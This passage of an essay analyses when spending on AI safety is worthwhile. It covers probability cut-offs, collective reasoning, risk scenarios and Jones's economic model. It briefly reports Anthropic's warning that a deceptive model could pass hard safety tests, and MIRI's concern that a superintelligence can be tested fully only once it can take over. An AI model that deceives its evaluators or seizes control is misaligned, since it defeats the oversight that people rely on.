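| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37, a difference that keeps nobody awake |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen |

The St. Petersburg game is worth about $13 with Buffon's cut-off and about $50 with Monton's. The choice of cut-off matters much more for AI safety. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's, the donor and the researcher in the example should ignore their chance of averting a catastrophe, but the laboratory and the government should not. Under Monton's, nobody should ignore it. Even a one-cent donation has one chance in 100 trillion of averting a catastrophe, which is 20 times his limit. The chance that Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger, one in 10 quadrillion,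 is below the limit.

Monton regards the cut-off as subjective within reason, so a critic may choose a higher one, such as one in 100,000. Each of the 10,000 people then has a tenth of the probability required, while the programme as a whole has a thousand times the probability required. An adviser who applied the rule to each applicant separately would turn them all away, leaving no staff for a programme that the same adviser would recommend to a government.

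*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* objects that, under any such threshold, one person could have to avoid a project that a group of 100 should go ahead with. For example, a team of ten might just reach the threshold when a team of nine would not, even though the tenth member adds no more than each of the others.

The rule also excuses carelessness. If 10,000 engineers each take a shortcut with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, each can call the danger negligible, but together they raise the risk by about one percentage point.

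### What a cut-off applies to

Kosonen asks whether discounting small probabilities defeats longtermism, the view that what matters most about our acts is their effect on the far future. She finds that this depends partly on what gets rounded down to zero.

The simplest rule, which she calls Naive Discounting, ignores any outcome whose probability is below the cut-off. This gives a critic of AI safety little support, because extinction from AI isn't negligible at 10%, or even at 0.1%, which Kosonen treats as a very conservative figure for the next hundred years. One researcher in the example lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9999%. Both figures are far above the cut-offs, so the change counts in full. The rule also gives no protection against the stranger in Thornley's coin case, where the chance of hell is about 50% whether or not he gets the wallet.

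The result reverses if we describe the outcomes more finely. Extinction by asteroid this century is one outcome, but so is extinction by an asteroid that strikes between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. If we divide the outcomes finely enough, the probability of each way humanity could die out falls below the cut-off, even if extinction is almost certain. Kosonen sees no privileged way to divide them, though she thinks any acceptable way must not lead us to ignore a total risk of one in six.

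She prefers Tail Discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the improbable extremes at both ends. Extinction counts, even if its probability is tiny, when it lies in the middle of the ranking. This happens if there is a reasonable chance of a better outcome and a reasonable chance of a worse one, such as a future with more suffering than happiness.

Critics of AI safety usually want to ignore a small difference-making probability, the chance that the outcome changes because a particular agent acts. Neither rule does this, but Kosonen's State Discounting does. It ignores the cases in which the act would avert a catastrophe if their total probability is below the cut-off.

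Her example is a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000. She could save about 2.5 lives by giving it to a malaria charity. If she gave it to AI safety instead, she would lower the risk by one in 10 billion, a hundredth of what the same sum does in the 10,000-person example. If her cut-off is higher than one in 10 billion, she should treat the gift to AI safety as achieving nothing and give to the malaria charity.

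Even without a cut-off, Shivani should give to the malaria charity if she counts only people now alive, because a one-in-10-billion chance of saving eight billion people saves 0.8 of a life in expectation. AI safety overtakes the malaria charity only if more than 25 billion future lives are at stake. Kosonen calculates that this requires humanity to last another 265 years on average, which Kosonen finds plausible. The cut-off therefore affects Shivani's choice only if she also gives weight to future generations.

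State Discounting can give contradictory advice. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the cut-off is (implausibly) 2%, and Shivani has three options.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Lives saved for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed programme | 4% | 1 |
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |

The rule ranks pure AI safety above the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. It ranks the malaria charity above the mixed programme, because a difference of one percentage point doesn't count and the charity saves two lives rather than one. But it also ranks the mixed programme above pure AI safety, because the difference is again one percentage point and the mixed programme saves one life rather than none. So whichever option Shivani picks, the rule ranks another above it.

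Comparing each option with doing nothing, instead of with the other options, avoids the cycle but can favour the worse option. In another of Kosonen's cases, one space programme gives humanity a 3% chance of surviving for two billion years and a 2% chance of surviving for five billion. A second gives a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. The first is never worse, and in one possible event it gives five billion years where the second gives two. But a cut-off just above 2% removes the five-billion-year futures from both calculations, so the second programme ranks higher.

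### Judging people singly or together

Kosonen's more general reply to the critics is about whose chances to count. She imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Firing has a small downside. If enough operators fire, one of them will probably succeed. But if each operator rounds a tiny chance down to zero, firing seems to have only a downside, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Following Derek Parfit, she calls this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each agent does better by the theory's own standard but together they do worse.

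To avoid this problem, people who discount small probabilities must consider whether the group they belong to has a non-negligible chance of success. Kosonen calls this Collective Difference-Making. She thinks AI safety meets this condition, since $1 billion of spending would plausibly lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. That figure is above Condorcet's cut-off for negligible probabilities but a tenth of Buffon's.

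She concludes that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, whether or not it is reasonable to judge people together. If it is, the group's chance is large enough to count. If it isn't, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas and is itself implausible. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) defends the same conclusion in a later version of the argument.

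A group's chance of making a difference can be smaller than the sum of its members' chances. Kosonen points out that if an enormous number of people all face the same mugger, the chance that any of them gains by paying is no greater than it was for one, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. AI safety could resemble this case. Suppose all 10,000 people work on one design that has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the design needs every one of them. Each person's Δ is one in a million, as before, but so is the group's. This programme would therefore fail a collective test that the original one would pass.

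Kosonen considers several reasons why an individual should care about the group's chance. The group may have a reason to act that gives each member a reason to play a part. An act may help bring about a result that would have happened anyway, as when someone votes for a candidate who wins easily. A person's decision may also be evidence of what similar people will decide. In that case, she should reason as if she were choosing for all of them, according to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. This last reason disappears if other people's decisions have little to do with hers.

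A commenter under *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* saw no good reason for someone who cares only about people's welfare to judge choices collectively. Such a person compares the options open to her, and "all 10,000 of us join" isn't one of them. If choices are judged collectively, whether an operator should fire at the asteroid also depends on how many other operators there are. Kosonen acknowledges that it is hard to say whom to count, or how anyone could know the number.

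The commenter is right that a researcher can't choose for her colleagues, but she can make her own decision without doing so. If she multiplies her one-in-a-million chance by the number of lives at stake, it is worth 8,000 lives, and she joins if that is worth more than what she gives up. The clash between the individual and the group comes from ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. It is serious for a cut-off of one in 100,000. With Monton's cut-off, it would arise only if people divided the one percentage point into more than 20 trillion parts. The 10,000-person example therefore doesn't refute his version of discounting, but that version gives a critic no reason to turn the researchers away.

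### Votes, seat belts and careers

People often act on chances of about one in a million. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging* puts the chance that a volunteer swings an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Some people think volunteering is a waste of time, but the post's author has never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The author guesses that a talented person who devotes a life to averting a global catastrophe has a chance of succeeding that is ten to a hundred times lower, or between one in a million and one in a billion. The chance for the researcher in the example is at the high end of that range.

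Parfit defended voting on similar grounds, as Kosonen recounts. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but when it does, it affects millions of people. If a vote has one chance in 10 million of electing a government that would make each of 300 million people $1,000 better off, its expected value to the public is $30,000. If we ignored chances smaller than one in 100,000, we would count that value as zero.

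Votes also have effects besides deciding who wins. A larger majority can strengthen a government even if the result was never in doubt, and a respectable defeat can persuade a party to run again. Many people also vote out of duty or loyalty and have never estimated their chance of being decisive, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they will act for a small chance of changing the result. Safety research can have by-products too, such as more reliable software, but someone who gives up another career for it usually hopes to help prevent a catastrophe.

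Election odds also rest on a record of past votes and margins, which AI safety lacks. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues, on the basis of what we can know, that it is sometimes reasonable to round very low probabilities down to zero. The quality of the evidence is a better reason to distrust a low probability than its size alone. An astronomer with good data might reasonably act on a one-in-a-trillion chance, while a made-up estimate of one in a million may deserve little trust. But when the evidence is poor, the true chance may also be larger than the estimate, so poor evidence is a stronger reason for using a more cautious figure than for rounding to zero.

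Everyday precautions avoid some of these difficulties because their effects are better understood. Airlines make pilots rehearse engine failures that most will never face, and skipping one session would almost certainly do no harm. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's examples of seat belts and bicycle helmets. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to take precautions against that risk.

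*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort. The fanaticism that worries philosophers means sacrificing any amount for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, while fastening a belt is more like picking up a free lottery ticket. The objection is fair. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10, so the fact that drivers will spend two seconds on it doesn't show that anyone should spend forty years.

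But the career also protects far more people. If the researcher gives up the chance to save about 89 lives through forty years of malaria donations, the sacrifice is about one ninety-millionth of the eight billion lives at stake. The same fraction of a life valued at $10 million is 11 cents, which would be a bargain for removing a one-in-a-million risk of one's own death. In proportion to what it protects, the career requires as small a sacrifice as the seat belt. It is still a lot to ask of one person for everyone else's benefit, and someone could raise that objection even if the odds were much better.

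The essay's other objection is that ignoring small risks leads to different choices depending on how the risk is divided. The chance of dying in a crash is about one in a million over a 500-mile journey and about one in 500 million over a single mile. A driver who ignores risks below a cut-off between those two figures would wear a seat belt if she thought about the whole journey, but not if she thought about one mile at a time. Over a lifetime, the chance is about one in 100, so the essay proposes that people who discount small probabilities should judge the habit of wearing a belt as a whole.

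The essay extends this to collective efforts. A $10 donation might look negligible by itself, but it is part of humanity's total spending on the problem, which might not be negligible. But if the best projects already had all the money they could use, and one more researcher could lower the risk by only one in 10^20, the author would ignore that chance and give to a malaria charity.

A reader accepted the argument for seat belts but not its extension to other people. A driver who talks herself out of wearing a seat belt today can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so today's decision affects her lifetime risk. A donor has much less influence over other people's decisions than the driver has over her own future ones. A person who discounts small chances could therefore consistently wear a seat belt on every trip and still decline to work on AI safety.

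### Aversion to making no difference

Some people have no probability cut-off but still turn down small chances of averting a catastrophe, because they hate the thought that their work might achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues distinguish this motive from benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. They report anecdotal evidence that many would-be benefactors spread their donations over several charities, or prefer fighting poverty to reducing existential risk, even if the alternative does more good on average. These people often explain their choice as risk aversion.

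The explanation works only if the risk they have in mind is to their own achievement. Someone who wanted to avoid risks to the world would be especially keen to make extinction less likely, since it is among the worst possible outcomes.

A benevolent person and a person who wants to make a difference can hope for different outcomes. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who can help to rescue people after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more lives, even though more people would die. His hope is harmless because he can't affect the landslide. Aversion to making no difference is more harmful because it changes what people do.

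Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or back a project that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The projects succeed or fail independently. Backing a project saves ten lives on average, but each donor would face a 99% chance of achieving nothing. If all the donors find that risk unacceptable and choose to save one life for certain, they save 10,000 people. If they had all backed projects, about 100 projects would have succeeded and saved about 100,000 people, and the chance of saving fewer than 10,000 would have been negligible. Each donor avoided a risk that the group as a whole hardly faced. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat.

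The 10,000 AI safety workers can't spread their risk in the same way, because there is only one catastrophe to avert. If their work can't cause a catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that the outcome will be the same with or without all of them. A group that strongly disliked making no difference might therefore also prefer forty years of malaria donations, which would save about 890,000 people, or 89 per worker. That choice would leave the risk of extinction at 10% instead of 9%, which means 80 million more expected deaths from extinction. A group that cared about how many people lived, and not how many it had saved, would join the programme, and an aversion to terrible outcomes would strengthen that preference.

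Greaves and colleagues also show that aversion to risk in the difference one makes can lead someone to choose a plainly worse set of prospects. Suppose that in an outbreak, without help, either nobody or ten people will survive, with equal chances. One vaccine saves four more people in either case, so four or 14 survive. Another saves 15 people if nobody would otherwise have survived, but kills five if ten would have, so 15 or five survive. The second vaccine is better, because it gives even chances of five and 15 survivors rather than four and 14. But someone averse to risk in her own difference may well choose the first, because it is certain to save four people, while the second is equally likely to save 15 or kill five.

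They stop short of calling such preferences immoral, and they discuss whether a wish for a meaningful life could justify them. *Better difference-making views* suggests several ways to revise the preference for people who want to keep some version of it. One is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them. Five survivors are then compared with four, and 15 with 14, so the second vaccine makes the bigger difference in both comparisons.

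## Why a higher risk can come with a lower chance of averting it

The baseline risk, p, and the efficacy of a measure, e, are separate inputs in the break-even formula, but the same facts about AI can determine both. If nobody can work out how to control a superintelligence, catastrophe is more likely, and research on controlling one is also more likely to fail.

Suppose the world is in one of three states, and someone proposes a measure that helps in only one of them.

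| World | Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 1% | None |
| Middle | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Hard | 99% | 99% | None |

Nobody knows which world we are in, so each person assigns a probability to each one. Someone who assigns 0.8 to the easy world and 0.1 to each of the others has a p of 0.8 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 99%, or 15.7%. The risk reduction, Δ, is 25 percentage points times the probability of the middle world, because the measure has no effect in the other two.

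| | Easy | Middle | Hard | p | Δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 2.5 points | 16% |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40.2% | 10 points | 25% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 84.3% | 2.5 points | 3% |

If all three agree about the loss, the measure is worth the same to the pessimist as to the optimist, even though the pessimist's p is more than five times as high. It is worth four times as much to the moderate, whose p is less than half the pessimist's.

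Bad news can therefore make the measure either more or less valuable. Moving 0.1 of the moderate's probability from the easy world to the middle one raises p to 45.1% and Δ to 12.5 points. Moving 0.1 from the middle world to the hard one instead also raises p to 45.1%, but lowers Δ to 7.5 points.

These results depend on the measure being useless in the hard world. If it lowered the risk there from 99% to 94%, Δ would be 6.5 points for the pessimist and 3 for the optimist, and the pessimist would have the stronger reason to pay for it.

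### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023, with no revision noted as of July 2026) similarly sorts the possibilities by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI.

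Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios and little in pessimistic ones. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so this view implies no particular p or Δ. But even someone who thinks the intermediate scenarios are unlikely can reasonably aim research at them. The pessimist in the example gives the middle world only one chance in ten, and the whole 2.5-point reduction comes from that world.

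Research could still help in a pessimistic scenario by persuading people to stop. Anthropic writes that it would then try to show that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI from being developed. Suppose such evidence raised the chance of a successful worldwide halt in the hard world by two percentage points. For the pessimist, that would add about 1.6 points to Δ, more than half of what the research adds by making AI safer in the middle world.

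It may be hard to tell which scenario is real. Anthropic warns that if models appear safe even on very hard tests, the scenario could be very optimistic or among the most pessimistic, since a model that was good at deception would also pass. Suppose the moderate sees such results and moves 0.1 of probability from the middle world to the easy one and another 0.1 to the hard one. The moderate's p is still 40.2%, but Δ falls from 10 percentage points to 5. Anthropic hopes that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, will help distinguish the two cases.

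### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. This claim is conditional on someone building one, so deriving p from it also requires the probability that someone does. MIRI's *The Problem* comes closer to giving a baseline risk. It reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

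MIRI has a high p, but it doubts that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would find a solution. It argues that too few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal, and that those who make proposals have strong incentives to exaggerate how promising they are. Researchers also cannot fully test a superintelligence until it has a real opportunity to take over, and by then a mistake could kill everyone. If MIRI is right about these obstacles, they make p high and the efficacy of present alignment research low.

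Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him telling the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty "shutting A.I. down", and anything else a consolation prize.

MIRI spent years on alignment research before it reached this position. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. It still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan that it knew of was even less likely to succeed. MIRI's p was very high and its Δ was low for every available plan, so it chose between plans by comparing their efficacies.

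Colleagues who agree that the danger is great can disagree about how well those interventions would work. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI should keep focusing substantially on research, especially technical work that supports regulation. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI laboratories than from substantial regulatory success within one to three years. According to another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

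One commenter on the update thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, many of them from similar starting assumptions, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, until Einstein abandoned that assumption. This argument is a reason to move probability from the hard world to the middle one. Another participant was confident that researchers would not solve alignment in time, but admitted that without that premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

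### The same risk and different measures

Suppose the original measure, which helps only in the middle world, is alignment research. A halt, by contrast, could work even if nobody understands how to make AI safe. Suppose an attempt at a worldwide halt has a 20% chance of holding, and a halt that holds removes all of the risk in every world. The attempt's efficacy is then 20% for everyone, so its Δ is a fifth of p.

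| | p | Δ from research | Δ from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 15.7% | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Moderate | 40.2% | 10 points | 8.0 points |
| Pessimist | 84.3% | 2.5 points | 16.9 points |

Leaving costs aside, the pessimist should strongly prefer the halt, while the moderate should prefer research. But p alone doesn't determine which measure is better. The moderate could have arrived at a p of 45.1% by coming to fear either the middle world or the hard world more. The halt lowers the risk by 9 points in both cases, but research lowers it by 12.5 points if the greater fear was of the middle world and by 7.5 points if it was of the hard world. Two people who reached the same p in these different ways should therefore choose different measures.

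This is also true of the widely quoted 10% estimates. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team and call a halt the only acceptable solution.

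But two people can both have a p of 10.8% if one gives the easy world 80% and the middle world 20%, while the other gives the easy world 90% and the hard world 10%. Research would lower the first person's p by five percentage points and leave the second person's unchanged.

Scher and colleagues give separate reasons to think a halt could work and weaker versions would not. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their proposed agreement would cover all countries, prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today,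 but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

The 20% in the example may therefore be far too high. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a moratorium must be lasting, global and enforceable and must cover every dangerous kind of AI activity, and an agreement could fail on any of these requirements. Still, the pessimist should prefer a halt if it has more than about a 3% chance of holding, because research removes only 3% of the pessimist's risk. The moderate should prefer a halt only if that chance is above about 25%.

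The two measures can also depend on each other. *On restraining AI development* considers scenarios in which humanity is killed or disempowered unless restraint gives alignment researchers more time, and MIRI thinks the research could take several generations. Suppose a few extra decades would let researchers cut the risk in the hard world from 99% to 50%. The delay and the research together would then remove 49 percentage points of risk, but the research would achieve nothing there without the delay, and the delay alone would only postpone the danger.

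### Thorstad's result about the value of survival

A high p can also reduce what humanity gains from surviving. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value because humanity could have an enormous future. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't live to enjoy much of that future.

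His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

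Now suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. Its value follows in three steps:

1. The measure lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of the century itself and the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r.
3. The measure is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

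The risk cancels out because, at a higher r, the measure is more likely to save humanity but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. The table shows this for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk.

| Risk per century | Reduction this century | Value of surviving the century | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
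| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

In the break-even formula's terms, f is the efficacy, r is the baseline risk and v/r is the loss. The formula holds the loss fixed as the risk varies, but here the loss shrinks as the risk grows. The measure is worth its cost if f × v exceeds that cost. This condition doesn't depend on r, so the measure is worth its cost at every level of risk or at none, and there is no break-even probability.

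Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points is less valuable when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% per century and 0.005v when it is 20%.

*High risk, low reward* also tests less restrictive assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r, so it is worth a tenth as much when the risk is ten times higher. With quadratic growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2% but only 4.5v at 20%. With no growth in value, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth about 0.56v at a risk of 20% and ten times as much at 2%.

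Safety work could still justify a great deal of spending, because a tenth of v is a tenth of the value of a century of human life. Thorstad disputes the claim that its value is astronomical, but he accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

### If the danger is temporary

Defenders of work on existential risk can reply that the risk will not stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries.

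Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let S be the expected value of the future once it is over. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The part before the plus sign is at most v. The rest can be far larger, because S is about 1,000v if the later risk is 0.1% per century and about 10,000v if it is 0.01%. But the measure secures that future only if it averts a catastrophe this century and humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries.

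The value of reducing risk therefore depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At a risk of 20% per century during the period and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on every day of a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving, but the second has almost no hope of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

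Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk could give safety work astronomical value, but he finds three arguments for expecting one inconclusive:

- Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how greater wisdom would cut the risk so far and so fast.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of the risk, whereas the dangers of AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally.
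- Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century and the total at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control Earth would be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that manages the other risks. An earlier version of the work, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), likewise limits its verdict to arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large omission for anyone weighing AI safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a one-off risk and that a benign one might neutralise other risks. If so, the dangerous period could end soon after the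 first superintelligence arrives. Supporters of this argument need to defend the claims that people will make that system safe and that they will keep it safe.

They don't have to be sure of it, though. In a discussion of his work, Thorstad agreed that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true would give risk reduction astronomical value. He replied that a case against longtermism can be built up from several considerations, each "shedding zeroes" from the total.

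In a less extreme example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century and the risk then falls from 20% to 0.01% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 200v in that case, so the 1% chance contributes 2v to the expected value, twenty times the answer from the constant-risk model. The 1% is the chance that survival is worth this much. The measure's Δ is still two percentage points, far larger than the odds in a Pascal's mugging.

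### When a higher risk strengthens the case

A measure's value is e × p × L, so doubling the risk p doubles that value if the efficacy e and the value of survival L stay fixed. L is fixed if only the lives of people now alive count, or if the danger ends after this century and the later risk doesn't depend on the present risk. For example, if the danger lasts one century (N = 1) and the later risk is 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 2v if that risk is 2% and 20v if it is 20%.

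If the dangerous period lasts longer, a higher risk raises the value only up to a point. The large term in the formula is greatest when r, the risk per century, is 1/N, where N is the number of centuries in the period. For a period of two centuries, the value therefore rises until the risk reaches about 50% per century, then falls because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive the next century. For a period of ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 10% per century.

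A measure's chance of averting catastrophe is most likely to stay the same as the risk rises if the measure works the same way whatever makes AI dangerous. One example is a laboratory refusing to build a system that nobody else could build. A worldwide halt shares some of this advantage because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. But if the risk is high because rival states are racing to build superintelligence, those states are also less likely to agree to a halt or comply with one.

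## Economic models that include the effect of the spending

In the examples so far, each measure had a fixed efficacy. In practice, the share of the risk that safety work removes depends on how much people spend on it, and the first billion dollars probably achieves more than the hundredth billion. Economists can model this relationship to estimate how much a society should spend.

Jones models how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk from AI. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. He adds that, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person. Both arguments use the size of the risk, p, but not how much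 of it the spending would remove. Jones acknowledges that the answer also depends on this, and he tries to include it in his model.

### The terms of Jones's model

In the model, the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. Four quantities determine how spending affects the danger. The values given here are those Jones uses in his main calculation.

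- δ0 is the baseline risk, the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety. He sets it at 1%.
- φ is the removable share, the largest part of the risk that any amount of money could remove. He sets it at 0.5.
- ξ is the effectiveness of spending, the fraction of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate. He also sets this at 0.5.
- T is the number of years before the danger comes, which he sets at 10.

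If the country spends a share s of its GDP on safety in each of those years, the residual risk is

δ = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

The first part in the brackets is the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second part shrinks as spending accumulates. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP. This removes half of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Doubling the spending lowers it only to 0.625%. Even infinite spending would leave it at 0.5%, so φ is an upper limit on efficacy, e.

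The best amount to spend satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being people would get from consuming a little more today. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the risk falls when safety spending, x, rises a little. V is the well-being people can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. A society should raise its safety spending until the two sides are equal, and consume the rest. If a life is worth $10 million, that point comes when another dollar per person lowers the risk by only about one in ten million. This is the break-even test applied to the last dollar instead of to a whole programme.

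The table gives the results for several sets of values. The last two columns follow from the residual risks that Jones reports.

| Values | Spending per year, share of GDP | Residual risk | Δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.33 points | 33% |
| δ0 = 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.11 points | 22% |
| δ0 = 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0.80 points | 40% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.07 points | 7% |
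| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.07 points | 7% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | 0.43 points | 43% |

The risk is 1% in four of the six rows, yet the recommended spending in those rows ranges from 5.9% to 15.8% of GDP. Making spending more effective can lower the optimal budget. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces it from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because a smaller budget is then enough to remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

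### When the best amount is zero

Jones also works out when a society should spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar achieves too little, which is approximately when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. By the time the danger comes, the rest of an average life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting. The removable risk is half of 1%, so WTP is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

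Now leave the risk at 1% and make the spending less effective:

- If φ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, WTP falls to 0.12 and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6.
- If ξ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, WTP stays at 0.6 and the left-hand side is 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Both results are below 1, so either change alone lowers the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero. With a 1% risk of extinction, the best policy can therefore be one of the largest public programmes in history or no programme, depending on the other assumptions.

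Even a much higher risk doesn't guarantee that spending is worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 10%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 1% of the removable part. WTP is then 6 and the left-hand side is 0.01 × 10 × 6 = 0.6, so the best budget is again zero.

### Assumed values for φ and ξ

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing δ0 uniformly from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99. He also varied the value of life and the length of the period. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best budget was still zero in 12.8% of the runs.

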